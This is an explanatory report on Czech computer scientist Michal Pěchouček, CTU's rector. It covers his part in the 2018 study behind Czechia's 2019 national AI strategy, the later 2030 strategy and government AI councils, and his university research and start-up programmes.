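# Michal Pěchouček and Czech National AI Policy

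## Who is Michal Pěchouček, and who makes AI policy in Czechia?

Michal Pěchouček (born 1972) is a Czech computer scientist and company founder who has been rector of the Czech Technical University in Prague (CTU) since 1 February 2026. His involvement in AI policy dates back to December 2018, when he and thirteen co-authors delivered a study of the country's AI potential that the government had commissioned ahead of its first national AI strategy. He later co-founded prg.ai, an association that aims to make Prague a European AI centre. In November 2026 he joined the Government Council for Artificial Intelligence, a new body of ministers and outside experts under the prime minister.

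### Career

Pěchouček studied technical cybernetics at CTU and knowledge systems at the University of Edinburgh, and joined the staff of CTU's Faculty of Electrical Engineering in 1998. There he founded the AI Center, which he still headed when he became rector. Its founding year is 2000 in his CV, Czech Technical University in Prague's *Michal Pěchouček* (2025), but 2001 in an interview with the magazine E15, which the Czech Technical University in Prague (2026) republished in July. He specialises in multi-agent systems, in which several independent programs have to coordinate or compete with one another. Agencies including NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the US Department of Defense funded projects he led, according to AI Center's *Michal Pěchouček*. He became a professor in 2010 and ran CTU's Department of Computer Science from 2016 to 2019. In those years he also led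 the Research Centre of Informatics, a CZK 500 million project.

Pěchouček also founded companies while working at the university. AgentFly Technologies (2008) works on autonomous air traffic control. Cognitive Security (2009) was a cybersecurity firm that the American network company Cisco bought in 2013. Pěchouček then founded Cisco's research and development centre in Prague and directed it until 2016. Blindspot Solutions (2015) developed AI for industry and was acquired by the Adastra Group, in 2018 according to his CV and in 2017 according to the AI Center's biography. He has also been an investor, and has been a partner in the American fund Evolution Equity Partners since 2017.

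Pěchouček was a department head at CTU when he worked on the 2018 study. In 2019 he became chief technology officer of Avast, a Czech antivirus company listed in London. The American firm NortonLifeLock took over Avast in 2022, the merged company took the name Gen Digital, and Pěchouček stayed as its chief technology officer until 2024. He continued to lead the AI Center throughout, so for five years he held a global executive post and a chair at a public university at the same time. This combination explains much of his standing, because few people in Czech AI can speak from experience about university research, startups and a multinational's product decisions.

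He told E15 that he chose academic work after Avast because he had gradually come to think a society's resilience depends more on its people than on its technology. He had first run for rector in 2017 and lost. When he ran again, CTU's Academic Senate had dismissed the rector, Vojtěch Petráček, in May 2025, and a vice-rector, Zbyněk Škvor, was leading the university (Czech Technical University in Prague, 2026). The Senate elected Pěchouček in October 2025 with 28 votes, over two other candidates. President Petr Pavel appointed him on 20 January 2026 for a four-year term.

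The post puts him in charge of about 18,000 students in eight faculties, according to CzechTrade's *Czech AI Expert Elected as Rector of Czech Technical University* (2025). He has less power than an outsider might assume. Pěchouček said in the E15 interview that a rector is not like the head of a company and depends on how well he can win others over. Changing a degree programme, for example, requires a slow, formal accreditation. A rector can serve at most two terms in a row.

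### Governments, ministries and committees

Andrej Babiš, the founder of the ANO movement, was prime minister when the cabinet approved the first AI strategy on 6 May 2019 (the 2019 strategy). A centre-right coalition under Petr Fiala took office at the end of 2021 and replaced the 2019 strategy in July 2024 with one running to 2030 (the 2030 strategy). Babiš returned to office in December 2025 and now governs with two smaller parties, SPD and the Motorists. The division of AI policy work among state bodies has changed along with the governments.

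The Office of the Government, the administrative staff of the prime minister and the cabinet, ordered the 2018 study, according to the study's summary report, *Výzkum potenciálu rozvoje umělé inteligence v České republice* (Faťun, Kučera and colleagues, 2018). The Ministry of Industry and Trade leads on the strategies themselves. OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note based on a 2024 survey, describes the ministry as the main coordinator of the 2030 strategy. The ministry shares responsibility for particular areas with the ministries of education, labour and the interior, the national cybersecurity agency, the Office of the Government, and the Research, Development and Innovation Council, which coordinates research policy across ministries.

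The industry ministry also funds research through its TWIST programme, worth CZK 5 billion between 2025 and 2031, which opened with a call for AI research and development. Most researchers, though, know state funding through the Technology Agency (TA ČR), which runs competitions for applied research grants, and the Czech Science Foundation (GA ČR), which does the same for basic research. The national AI strategy, which neither agency sets, gives them tasks. *Stanovisko k Národní strategii umělé inteligence v České republice*, comments on the 2019 draft from the main employers' body, the Confederation of Industry (Svaz průmyslu a dopravy ČR), reproduces one such task, which was for the two agencies to prepare their first two separate calls for AI projects by 2021. The OECD puts government spending on AI research and development at CZK 1.2 to 1.3 billion a year from 2021 to 2023.

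The AI Committee is responsible for coordinating all these offices. The Czech government's draft of March 2019, *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice*, made a deputy industry minister the chair and reserved other seats for the deputy chair of the research council, the head of the investment agency CzechInvest, a deputy education minister, and the vice-president of the Confederation of Industry who ran its AI platform. The cabinet was to receive a progress report every year. According to the OECD, the committee also oversees revisions of the strategy and is the main place where public and private players in Czech AI meet.

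The committee has since become part of the Government Council for the Information Society. *Statut Rady vlády pro informační společnost* (Vláda ČR, 2026) defines the council as a permanent advisory and coordinating body for digital policy. Slides from the council's June meeting, *Jednání Rady vlády pro informační společnost* (Rada vlády pro informační společnost, 2026), show the AI Committee as one of several committees beneath it. The committee is still active, and on 1 December 2026 the industry ministry's feed, Průmysl a obchod ČR (2026), reported a session that covered topics including public administration, the labour market, European regulation and the Czech bid for an AI "gigafactory", a very large computing site.

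Czechia also has a Government Commissioner for AI, who coordinates work on AI across ministries. The cabinet appointed Lukáš Kačena to the post on 12 January 2026, with effect from 1 February. Jan Kavalírek had been commissioner until 2025 (*prg.ai newsletter #57*, 2026). Kačena had directed prg.ai since April 2022, and *prg.ai Leadership Changes* (2026) lists his priorities as the use of AI in public administration and a more active Czech role in European digital policy. In his March slides, *AI jako priorita vlády* (2026), Kačena planned central coordination of the state's AI projects, a shared store of models and code for public bodies, vouchers for companies' pilot projects and a startup law for 2027. The same month, the council for the information society (Rada vlády pro informační společnost, 2026) had before it a proposal to make him chair of the AI Committee.

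The newest body is the Government Council for Artificial Intelligence, which the cabinet decided to create on 9 November 2026. Babiš credited the idea to Vladimír Mařík, the founder of CTU's institute for informatics, robotics and cybernetics (CIIRC), according to Hospodářské noviny's *Je to velké téma, říká o AI Babiš a založí Radu vlády* (2026). The prime minister chairs the council, with industry minister Karel Havlíček as first deputy chair and Kačena as executive deputy chair. Its tasks are to coordinate how the national strategy is carried out and to prepare proposals for the cabinet's major decisions on AI. The industry ministry runs the council within the ministry's existing budget, and members are unpaid.

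The council's formal role overlaps heavily with that of the AI Committee, which was already responsible for overseeing the strategy. In practice, the difference is that the council's outside members are supposed to take their suggestions straight to Kačena, the relevant ministers or Babiš, "without intermediaries", as Kačena told Brejlová in *Česko má Radu pro umělou inteligenci, členy jsou Pěchouček nebo Rehák*. Kačena said that a conversation with Singapore's ambassador about that country's AI council had been an inspiration. Lukáš Benzl, who heads the Czech Association of Artificial Intelligence, a business group, warned in Hospodářské noviny that the council must produce concrete measures, not just strategies and discussions. The council is less than a month old, so it has no record to judge yet.

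On the same day in November, the cabinet approved a bill on enforcing the European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk. The bill would make the Czech Telecommunication Office the main supervisor, with the central bank and the data protection office responsible for certain areas. Parliament still has to pass it.

### AICzechia

Researchers had begun to organise well before this, forming AICzechia, a national platform of academic AI teams, on 16 January 2019, while the first strategy was still in draft. When the platform held its first plenary meeting that March, the Czech Technical University in Prague (2019) described it as the industry ministry's partner in preparing an AI action plan. According to figures the platform collected, almost 900 people worked in academic AI research, which had running costs of more than CZK 900 million in 2018.

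Pěchouček was a member of AICzechia but did not lead it. Mařík was the interim head, and at the third plenary on 17 June 2019 he proposed that Jan Černocký, of the Brno University of Technology, take over as chair. The press release from that meeting, CIIRC ČVUT's *Potřebujeme, aby Česko vystupovalo v oblasti umělé inteligence jednotně, říká AICZECHIA* (2019), counts 42 representatives of Czech research groups and lists eight members from CTU: Pěchouček, Mařík, Jiří Matas, Tomáš Svoboda, Robert Babuška, Josef Šivic, Josef Urban and Jan Šedivý.

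That June, the platform argued that Czechia had to present a single front abroad, with the government behind it, if it wanted European support and a European centre of excellence in AI. Mařík spoke of finding a consensus between basic and applied research, and between Prague and the rest of the country, which suggests that neither consensus existed yet. Veronika Kramaříková, a director from the industry ministry, attended and agreed on the need for unity. All this made AICzechia a recognised partner of the ministry, and the government thanked it by name in the final strategy, *Národní strategie umělé inteligence v České republice* (Vláda ČR, 2019). AICzechia was still not a state body, and joining it did not make its members government advisers.

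### His policy roles

The table sets out what Pěchouček has done in or near Czech AI policy, and in what capacity.

| Date | Role | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| December 2018 | One of fourteen authors of the 2018 study for the Office of the Government | Commissioned author |
| 2019 | One of eight members of AICzechia from CTU | Platform member |
| From May 2019 | Co-founder of prg.ai; chair of its executive committee as of October 2025 | Co-founder |
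| From 1 February 2026 | Rector of CTU | University head |
| From 9 November 2026 | Member of the Government Council for Artificial Intelligence | Official adviser, unpaid |

He has no documented seat on any government council, committee or advisory team in the almost eight years between the study and the council. Under philanthropy and public service, his CV of October 2025 lists prg.ai, the editorial board of the newspaper Deník N and several charities, but no state body. The closest he came to official recognition in that period was the Karel Kramář Medal for lifetime achievement in research, which the then prime minister, Fiala, awarded him in 2023. It would therefore be wrong to say he was a government adviser before November 2026, however often he spoke about what the government should do.

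Outside the state, he is also the board member responsible for innovation at the American Chamber of Commerce in the Czech Republic, according to AmCham's *Michal Pěchouček*. The chamber represents business to the government, so what he says in that role is lobbying, not the speech of a public official.

The source for Pěchouček's place on the new council is Brejlová's report for the news site Lupa.cz, which lists him as CTU's rector. The other members it names are Ondřej Vlček, founder of the company Aisle; Jan Hajič, who leads the European language-model project OpenEuroLLM; Klára Jelínková, a vice-president of Harvard University; Mařík; and Martin Rehák, founder of the company Resistant AI. Mařík was Pěchouček's colleague in AICzechia, and Pěchouček has been an investor in Resistant AI since 2019. Kačena, who is to take the council's suggestions to the ministries, came to government from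 the association Pěchouček helped to found.

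## What did he contribute to the 2019 National AI Strategy?

Pěchouček's one documented contribution to the 2019 strategy is that he co-wrote the 2018 study the government used as its model. He was one of the study's fourteen authors and one of eight who worked on the part about technology. Much of the study's diagnosis and many of its recommendations reappear in the strategy, but the published texts don't show which were his.

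### How the study came about

The Office of the Government commissioned the work through a small tender under a larger contract on "Society 4.0", a term for the social consequences of the fourth industrial revolution. The Technology Agency paid for it. *Analysis of the Development Potential of Artificial Intelligence in the Czech Republic* (Faťun, Kučera and colleagues, 2018), the English summary report, lists three teams of authors: five people from the Technology Centre of the Czech Academy of Sciences, six from the Academy's Institute of State and Law, and three from the AI Center (Luboš Král, Pěchouček and Jiří Vokřínek).

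The team wrote separate studies on technology, on social and economic effects, and on law and ethics, and condensed them into the summary report of 20 December 2018. Near the end of the work, experts from government, business and universities commented on it at a workshop, and the team included the workshop's main conclusions in the final versions. The team attached a disclaimer that the views were its own and not the position of the Office of the Government or the government as a whole. The study should therefore not be quoted as government policy, even though the state commissioned and paid for it.

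*Analýza pozice České republiky v oblasti technologického rozvoje umělé inteligence* (Král, Pěchouček and colleagues, 2018), the technology part, lists the three authors from the AI Center before the five from the Technology Centre. The summary report reverses this order. This suggests that the AI Center led the work on technology, though the title page does not show which of the eight authors wrote which chapters. The AI Center's authors are listed alphabetically, so Pěchouček's second place does not indicate how much he wrote.

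### What the team found about Czech AI research

By the team's account, Czech public research in AI was strong in 2018 and covered all the main technologies. The number of AI publications per year had roughly tripled since 2005, and Král and colleagues found that these publications were cited more than the world average for the field. But Czech research as a whole had grown just as fast, so AI's share of it had barely changed, while AI's share of research was rising in the United States, Japan and some EU countries.

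Targeted support for AI, the public research money that agencies award to projects through competitions, grew from a low base. It roughly doubled between 2007 and 2017, when it reached CZK 260 million. Faťun and colleagues expected it to pass CZK 400 million in 2018, based on the planned budgets of projects already under way. Eight public bodies funded AI projects between 2015 and 2017, but none had a programme devoted to AI. The closest were Technology Agency calls that favoured projects in "Industry 4.0", or digitally connected manufacturing.

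Universities received almost 80% of the targeted support in those three years, and companies about 20%. CTU received CZK 114 million, more than any other university and slightly more than the Brno University of Technology, which received CZK 107 million. The AI Center's researchers were therefore assessing a funding system that had given their own university the most money. The figures come from the state's research database and are probably sound, but the researchers then recommended more support, which they had an interest in doing.

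Targeted grants were also only part of AI teams' funding. An appendix to the approved strategy from Vláda ČR (the Czech government) puts the teams' total funding at CZK 946 million, of which 341 million came from Czech targeted grants, 219 million from general institutional funding and 135 million from industry. CTU's teams had CZK 381 million of the total, including about three quarters of the industry money.

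According to Faťun and colleagues, the greatest weakness was that public research organisations could not retain capable Czech researchers, many of whom were moving to private companies, and attracted few foreign researchers with good results and reputations.

The Czech AI industry was small. The team counted 37 AI start-ups, most of which built supporting tools rather than finished products for a particular industry. It therefore expected the successful ones to be sold to foreign investors instead of growing into strong Czech companies. It also found that the Czech start-ups had raised about as many crowns as the world's 100 most significant start-ups had raised dollars, or roughly a twentieth as much. Most large companies working on AI in Czechia had foreign owners, and the parent companies often used the research results abroad.

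The study is less convincing on whether research money was going to the right places. It lists as a strength that applied research was heading for the sectors where AI would have the largest effect, but it also describes the direction of applied projects as "not optimal". Its own figures support the second assessment. Of 105 applied AI projects that started between 2012 and 2017, only five were in administrative services, trade or mining, which the team considered among the most exposed sectors.

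### Jobs and the law

In the part on social and economic effects, Faťun and colleagues estimated that machines would be able to replace more than half of the required skills in 11% of occupations within five years, and in the vast majority of today's professions within thirty. These figures describe what the technology could do, not how many jobs would be lost. They also expected new professions to appear, and thought workers with middling qualifications and incomes faced the highest risk. Low-paid manual work is often too cheap to be worth automating, while highly qualified work was still too hard to automate.

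In their part, the lawyers were fairly relaxed about existing law, which they thought courts could mostly apply to AI by analogy. But they noted gaps in Czech law, which did not allow the testing of partly autonomous vehicles and left it unclear who held the rights to AI-generated works. They also wanted a duty to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot.

### The recommendations

The team's first request on research was for a national AI strategy that would direct scarce money to a few selected areas. It also wanted existing grant programmes to include clearly defined support for AI, and universities to make their intellectual property easy for companies to try out, earning their return later if a product succeeds. It asked the state to stop judging projects on disruptive technology by expected sales and market research, and to offer grants to young engineers who want to turn their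 research into a start-up. These last two ideas would suit people who found companies while working at a university, as Pěchouček had done several times, but the study does not attribute them to him.

On education, Faťun and colleagues called for reform at every level, with more emphasis on computational thinking, creativity and cooperation and less on specific knowledge. They said schools needed better equipment, and teachers needed more training and a higher social status. They thought secondary technical schools and bachelor's programmes could prepare people for many AI jobs without a degree in engineering or a doctorate, and that students of medicine, law and journalism should also learn about AI.

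The lawyers mostly proposed light rules, in the form of codes of conduct, certification and guidance on interpreting existing law. They also proposed studying two newer instruments, regulatory sandboxes and data trusts. A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under supervision before the full rules apply, and a data trust is an arrangement for managing shared data on behalf of those who provide it.

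### What the government adopted, changed and dropped

The government took note of the study early in 2019 and told the industry ministry to write a strategy by 30 April. (The strategy gives both 28 January and 28 February as the date.) The ministry had a draft by 18 March, and the cabinet approved the final text on 6 May. Both versions call the study the *předloha*, or model, for the strategy. The table follows six of its subjects through the two texts.

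| Subject | 2018 study | March 2019 draft | Approved strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Clearly defined AI support within existing programmes | Two separate AI calls by 2021 | Calls that include specific support for AI, with no number |
| Doctorates | Broader study programmes and AI courses | 40 graduates of an English-language AI doctorate by 2027, and an industrial doctorate | First graduates by 2027, with no number; no industrial doctorate |
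| Ownership | Start-ups with a Czech majority share | Complete value chains "in Czech hands" | Complete value chains in Czechia, with an emphasis on attracting investment |
| Schools | Better equipment for digital literacy | Better equipment for digital literacy and AI teaching | The same measure |
| New legal instruments | Analysis of sandboxes and data trusts | Analysis of both | Analysis of sandboxes; data trusts as one possible option |
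| Effects on society | A specialised centre to assess them | An expert platform on law and ethics, and an action plan on AI's effects | An expert platform and forum on law and ethics; no action plan |

The general direction survived, and most of the losses came between March and May, when the Czech government loosened firm commitments. In the draft, the government also planned an agency to fund advanced research without a prescribed purpose, which is not among the study's listed recommendations. By May this had become an analysis of possible funding tools, although the approved text's diagram of new instruments still shows a "fund/agency".

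The final version did strengthen some parts of the draft. The draft had promised "support" for new doctoral programmes in AI, and the final version specified financial support. The Czech government also gave universities, the head of the Academy of Sciences and the Technology Agency seats on the AI Committee, which the draft had not done. The chatbot duty appears in neither version and came to Czechia later through the EU's AI Act.

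### One recommendation: keep and attract top researchers

The study mainly proposed funding to address the greatest weakness it had identified. Faťun and colleagues wrote that it was "very difficult, almost impossible" to find money to approach leading foreign researchers or to give Czech researchers a long-term reason to stay in the public sector. They asked for dedicated funding for top foreign researchers working in Czechia, and for more programmes that let researchers move between institutions and companies.

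In the March draft, this became a long list of measures. The Czech government planned special grants by 2021 for postgraduates and researchers, faster residence and work permits, and up to nine months for foreign researchers to look for work after finishing a project. By 2027, the state was to be recruiting abroad and running programmes to bring Czechs home. Doctoral stipends were to be high enough for students to do research full time.

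The approved strategy kept nearly all of this, and the Czech government added a goal for 2035 of being a country attractive to excellent AI researchers from all over the world. But the emphasis shifted, and the most detailed measures were about permits and paperwork, which help foreigners to come but do little for a Czech researcher with a better offer from a company. The chapters on research and funding promise "financial and non-financial support" for keeping researchers, but don't specify an amount, a number of posts or a salary target.

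The official evaluation does not show whether any of it worked. Vláda ČR's *Národní strategie umělé inteligence České republiky 2030* gives the published results only as totals, with no separate result for the measures on researchers. It again makes "excellent scientists" a goal, but still relies on AICzechia's 2018 survey for the size of the research community. That survey found about 950 specialists and more than 400 doctoral students, and without a newer count it is impossible to tell whether Czechia has become better at keeping them.

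### Who wrote the strategy?

The strategy's acknowledgements name no individual expert. The Czech government thanks "the whole academic team" and private-sector representatives in three platforms: AICzechia, the Confederation of Industry's AI platform, and Prague.ai, apparently an early name for prg.ai. It also thanks the ministries and experts from the Academy of Sciences. The government thanks Pěchouček only implicitly, as one of AICzechia's dozens of members.

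The study and the strategy overlap, and the description of the study as a model is strong evidence that the ministry worked from it. The strategy's chapters open with descriptions of the Czech situation that draw mainly on the study and on the Confederation's own survey of companies. The chapter on education, for example, uses the study's estimate that technology could replace some of the skills of 1.3 million Czech employees within five years.

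This does not show that Pěchouček caused any particular measure. He worked on the study with thirteen other people, and the estimate about employees comes from the part on social and economic effects, which his group did not lead. The strategy's seven chapters follow the European Commission's Coordinated Plan on AI of December 2018, which asked every member state for a national strategy by mid-2019. Czechia would probably have written one without the study, and many of the measures, such as support for start-ups and digital skills, were common ideas at the time. Of the three teams, only the lawyers seem to have gained a formal role. The approved text made their Institute of State and Law jointly responsible for the chapter on law and ethics and gave its director a seat on the AI Committee, but it gave the AI Center no such position.

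### How the strategy fared, and what replaced it

The National AI Strategy had a weakness that was visible from the beginning. It set target years for its goals (2021, 2027 or 2035) but no deadlines for the tools meant to achieve them, and it did not change the division of powers between ministries. Coordination therefore depended on ministries choosing to cooperate.

The industry ministry and the other institutions responsible for the strategy evaluated it at the turn of 2022 and 2023. Of 177 goals, 49 had been met, 93 were in progress and 35 had not been carried out. The results for the 90 short-term goals are more telling because their 2021 deadline had passed. Of these, 39 were complete, 38 were in progress and 13 had not been carried out. Vláda ČR reports the most progress on education and the labour market and the most failures on law and ethics. Some short-term research goals were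 also unfulfilled.

Six years after the 2018 study, the funding gap it had found was only partly closed. The Czech government called public support for AI research insufficient and warned that the country could quickly lose its research potential without long-term, dedicated funding. Some grant competitions had begun to name AI as a topic, but the government wanted many more to do so.

The 2030 strategy tries to clarify who is responsible for what through a separate action plan, which is supposed to name an institution and a funding source for each project. Security is now its own area, while research funding and international cooperation no longer have separate chapters. The budget is hard to determine. The OECD gives a total of about CZK 19 billion for active projects in 2025, but this covers the country's whole digitalisation plan, of which AI is one part.

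Pěchouček has no documented personal role in the update. A working group of officials, companies, academics and non-profit organisations, set up under the AI Committee, helped define the goals. The ministry also ran a public consultation in the summer of 2023, with 517 respondents. Two organisations close to him contributed. prg.ai helped the Aspen Institute hold expert round tables, and AICzechia worked with the Technology Centre on an analysis of Czech AI research. The Czech government also lists Avast, Cognitive Security and Resistant AI among the country's notable AI companies. These connections reflect his standing in the field, but they don't show that he helped write the text.

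### The weaknesses of 2018 and 2026

In his March 2026 slides, Kačena gave his own list of Czech weaknesses. The country had good technical education but fewer ICT specialists than average. Support for AI research was weak, talent was moving abroad, companies and the state were slow to adopt AI, and Czechia depended on foreign technology.

Most of this would have been familiar to the 2018 team. Both lists include the loss of talent, though Kačena spoke of people going abroad, while the study put more weight on moves to private companies. Both also include foreign dependence, but Faťun and colleagues worried that foreign headquarters would decide when Czech factories and offices adopted AI, whereas Kačena worried about relying on foreign technology.

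Research funding is the hardest item to compare because the result depends heavily on what counts as AI. The OECD's figure of CZK 1.2 to 1.3 billion a year for 2021 to 2023 is about three times the CZK 400 million that the team expected for 2018. The Technology Centre found CZK 11.44 billion of public money for AI-related projects since 2017. According to Vláda ČR, only about 2 billion of this went to basic research on AI and a similar amount to applied research. The rest paid for projects that were not mainly about developing AI.

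Czechia now has a national strategy, and its AI researchers have their own association, AICzechia, so two of the weaknesses from 2018 are gone. Both were organisational problems that the state and the universities could solve fairly cheaply. Fixing the remaining weaknesses requires steady funding, or working conditions good enough to compete with companies and foreign universities.

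## What does he want the state to do for research and education?

Pěchouček wants the state to pay universities more per student, help rebuild student housing, make degrees in English free for EU citizens, and restrict phones in schools. The list is short because most of his programme as rector relies on CTU's own budget and private donations. His argument has changed little since 2019. He believes competitive AI companies grow around excellent research, and that Czechia needs people from abroad and closer ties between universities and companies to make the most of its own research.

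### prg.ai

CTU, Charles University, the Czech Academy of Sciences and the City of Prague launched prg.ai on 16 May 2019, ten days after the cabinet approved the first AI strategy. Pěchouček, a co-founder, opened the event and presented the association's targets, according to GoodAI's *Launch of prg.ai* (2019). He said in Charles University's press release, *Praha chce přitáhnout experty na umělou inteligenci* (2019), that the main goal was to attract "the best brains from abroad" and interest more people in working in Prague. Uhlíková (2019) reported in *Praha chce přitáhnout experty na umělou inteligenci* that his models were North America and Britain, where AI centres had been drawing talented scientists from around the world for some time.

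The association set targets for the next five years. According to the press release, it wanted Czechia to have 5,000 AI researchers and developers, 500 AI graduates, and fifty new companies every year. GoodAI, a Prague company that supported the association, gives the first target as 5,000 AI jobs in Prague, while Uhlíková wrote of 5,000 new jobs. GoodAI also lists a target of 50 million in investment a year but doesn't name the currency.

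The deadline passed in May 2024, and these differences leave it unclear what to count. The existing figures don't show whether prg.ai reached its targets, and the 2030 strategy's count of academic researchers predates prg.ai. The target for companies was especially ambitious, since the 2018 study had found only 37 AI start-ups in the country. CTU can't have contributed much through spin-offs, the companies that universities set up to use their research. Its vice-rector for entrepreneurship, Jakub Nešetřil, told Brejlová in *ČVUT chce být českým Stanfordem* that it had created three in about twenty years up to mid-2025. However, students and researchers also start companies with no formal link to the university, which his figure would not include.

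Even a full count would not show how much prg.ai contributed, because demand for AI specialists rose everywhere after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

### Recruiting from abroad

In his election programme, *Vision for CTU for 2026-2030*, Pěchouček (2025) described the university as closed in on itself and unattractive to foreign applicants. He also complained of low citation rates and "academic inbreeding", meaning that CTU employs too many people who have only ever been at one university. He promised a strategy to take CTU from 189th place into the top 100 of the QS ranking for engineering and technology within ten years.

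He has started with three programmes for researchers, two of which bring people in from outside.

| Programme | For whom | Maximum support | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTU Starting Grant | Up to ten early-career researchers with experience abroad, to found their own groups | CZK 4 million a year each for three years | CTU's central budget and the host faculties or institutes |
| Interdisciplinary Near Future Challenge | Up to ten teams of young CTU researchers from different faculties | CZK 6 million each over two years | Five private donors, with CZK 30 million between them |
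| ČVUT-Bakala Distinguished Chair | One senior scientist, from March 2027 | Almost $1.5 million over three years | Bakala Foundation ($1 million) and CTU (about $460,000) |

The Starting Grant opened as he took office. CTU received 93 applications from 29 countries, and an international jury chose 20 finalists (CTU, 2026). Some winners may not be new to the university, because people already working there can apply if they have substantial experience abroad, according to CTU's grant page. In June he told the car industry's association that CTU had set aside CZK 50 million for the ten groups (AutoSAP, *How a cathedral is built according to Michal Pěchouček, Rector of CTU*, 2026). Ten groups on the maximum grant would cost CZK 120 million over three years, so the host faculties or later budgets would have to cover the rest.

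He took the idea from Charles University, which has run a similar programme, Primus, for years. In *Odpovědi Michal Pěchoučka na otázky z akademické obce*, his written answers before the election, Pěchouček pointed out that the university had won eight European Research Council grants in the previous year. This is encouraging, but Charles University is much larger and covers more subjects, so Primus may explain only part of its success.

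The donor-funded programmes are less secure. Giving all ten teams in the Near Future Challenge the maximum would cost CZK 60 million, twice what the donors have given. In July, when the Simona Kijonková Foundation became the fifth donor, Pěchouček told CTU (2026) that private support for university research was still rare in Czechia.

CTU could rise in the rankings even if none of this worked. In the same written answers, Pěchouček proposed to narrow CTU's definition of an academic, so that the rankings would no longer divide its research results among staff whose jobs do not involve research. He argued that other universities already do this. The change may be fair, but it would raise CTU's citations per academic without improving its research.

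### Student founders

Pěchouček wants CTU to help found 20 start-ups a year. His model is the Technical University of Munich, whose incubator produces about 140. CTU is now creating spin-offs faster, with six in the year to June 2026, although some predate his term.

Pěchouček and Nešetřil tell founders to leave the university if their company needs all their time. Pěchouček told Brejlová that successful founders had to risk everything on their company at some stage, and that a part-time university job makes this harder. His own career is at least a partial counterexample, since he founded three companies while working at CTU.

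The university can remove some of the obstacles itself. A research team wins grants partly on the strength of its articles, so a head of department who loses researchers to a start-up also loses funding. Pěchouček therefore wants to judge deans and heads of department partly on the start-ups their staff set up. CTU also takes 10% of each spin-off's sales and a 10% stake that later investment doesn't dilute. According to an article that CTU (2026) republished in June, Nešetřil wants to lower both but would not give a figure.

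Funding is a harder problem. Nešetřil is building a team of about 50 people to turn research into companies, which could cost hundreds of millions of crowns over the roughly seven years before results appear. He admitted that CTU could not do this without outside help. For now, CTU shares some of the work with others. In November it opened Vector Space, which has room for up to twenty start-up teams, with the neighbouring University of Chemistry and Technology, the technology-transfer company IOCB Tech and the National Technical Library. Brejlová reported in *Tažení na výchovu podnikatelů a lídrů z vysokých škol pokračuje* that Pěchouček spoke at the opening about "removing barriers between academia and business" and attracting private capital.

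### The National Center for Artificial Intelligence

The state does fund the largest new project linking Czech AI research with companies, the National Center for Artificial Intelligence. CTU launched the center in April 2026 at its institute CIIRC, which coordinates it. The Technology Agency is providing nearly CZK 400 million of a budget of more than CZK 500 million, according to CIIRC CTU's *The National Center for Artificial Intelligence is launching*. The project was one of four selected from 19 proposals.

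The centre has 36 partners, including six universities, 25 industrial partners, a hospital, the city of Liberec and prg.ai. They must deliver almost a hundred outputs and pilot projects in areas such as manufacturing, transport, energy, medicine and security. The planned results include digital twins (virtual copies of machines or processes), specialised algorithms, and systems in which several AI agents work together. The centre will also advise public bodies on AI policy. Large and medium-sized companies take part without a subsidy, which suggests they expect it to be useful, but the state pays roughly three quarters of the total cost.

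Přemysl Šůcha of CIIRC leads the research, and Vladimír Mařík chairs the project board, on which Kačena also sits. Pěchouček heads the coordinating university and has past ties to three of the companies involved: AgentFly Technologies, Blindspot Solutions and Avast.

At the launch he told Czech Television that no place is highly competitive in AI without leading research at its centre. He thought Czech research was good enough for the country to set trends instead of catching up (transcript, CTU 2026). The first claim is plausible, but good research is not sufficient, since the 2018 study found strong Czech research alongside a small AI industry. The new centre is supposed to close this gap, but its outputs are still plans, so it is too early to say whether it will.

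In the same interview he said that CTU's most important task in AI was to prepare scientists in every field to use it. He expects them to use AI for programming, testing hypotheses, reading the literature and writing articles, while people continue to decide which problems to study.

### Company influence

Mareš (2026) writes in *Zakladatelé místo zaměstnanců. Pěchouček mění ČVUT ve startupovou líheň* that Czech academics have historically feared business gaining too much influence over universities, and that Pěchouček is taking the opposite course. In autumn 2026, Pěchouček set up a 19-member industrial council to help remove obstacles to cooperation. Hronová (2026), in *Průša, Kijonková, Vlček a další. Pěchouček ulovil byznysové špičky*, lists the entrepreneur Simona Kijonková as a member. Her foundation also finances the Near Future Challenge.

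Pěchouček says he doesn't want CTU to work for companies on their terms. He told AutoSAP that companies want solutions within three to six months, and that their own people are better at finding them. He said it would make no sense to adapt the university to short-term tasks, and that companies should instead use it to see where technology will be in five or ten years. His example was Toyota, which has worked with the CTU professor Jiří Matas on computer vision for cars for about 15 years. He also said that 90% of the work at CTU was publicly funded open research.

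This answers the worry that CTU could become a cheap development department. It is less convincing on who decides what to study, because Pěchouček's measures of success reward work for customers who can pay. In the AutoSAP interview he said a university's usefulness to society is proportional to the money it draws from industry, though he gave equal weight to the quality of its publications. In his written answers he called licences and the income from them the most important sign of good applied research, followed by money from contract research. These measures would undervalue research that mainly benefits, for example, schools or small towns.

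Donors can also influence the choice of subjects. Brejlová reports in *ČVUT má milion pro špičkové vědce ze zahraničí* that the Bakala chair has priority fields, including AI, quantum technology and robotics, and that the foundation chose CTU partly because Pěchouček had long sat on its expert scholarship committee. An open international competition will decide who gets the post, which is a sensible safeguard.

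### What only the state can do

Pěchouček promised to lobby other rectors and the government to change the law so that free tuition at CTU depends on EU citizenship, rather than on whether the course is in Czech, as it does now. A French student could then take a degree in English without paying, while a Ukrainian studying in Czech could lose the right to free tuition. The change would fit his plan to make English CTU's second working language, but someone would have to replace the fees that EU students now pay.

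Before the election he promised to press the education ministry for more funding per student. He also wanted a special state grant for CTU's dilapidated dormitories, and expected rebuilding them to cost billions of crowns. If no grant programme opened within two years, CTU would have to find the money elsewhere, for example through a loan or a partnership with a private company.

The government is moving in the other direction. According to Novinky's *Nestačí to. Vysoké školy kvůli nedostatku peněz zřejmě omezí přijímání studentů* (2026), it allocated universities CZK 35.9 billion for 2027, about 293 million less than in 2026, and rectors expected to admit roughly 59,000 new students instead of 70,000. Research was to get CZK 2 billion more, but Komm (2026) pointed out in *Tahle země vážně není pro vědce* that this was half the increase proposed to the government, and argued that science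 would lose income in real terms.

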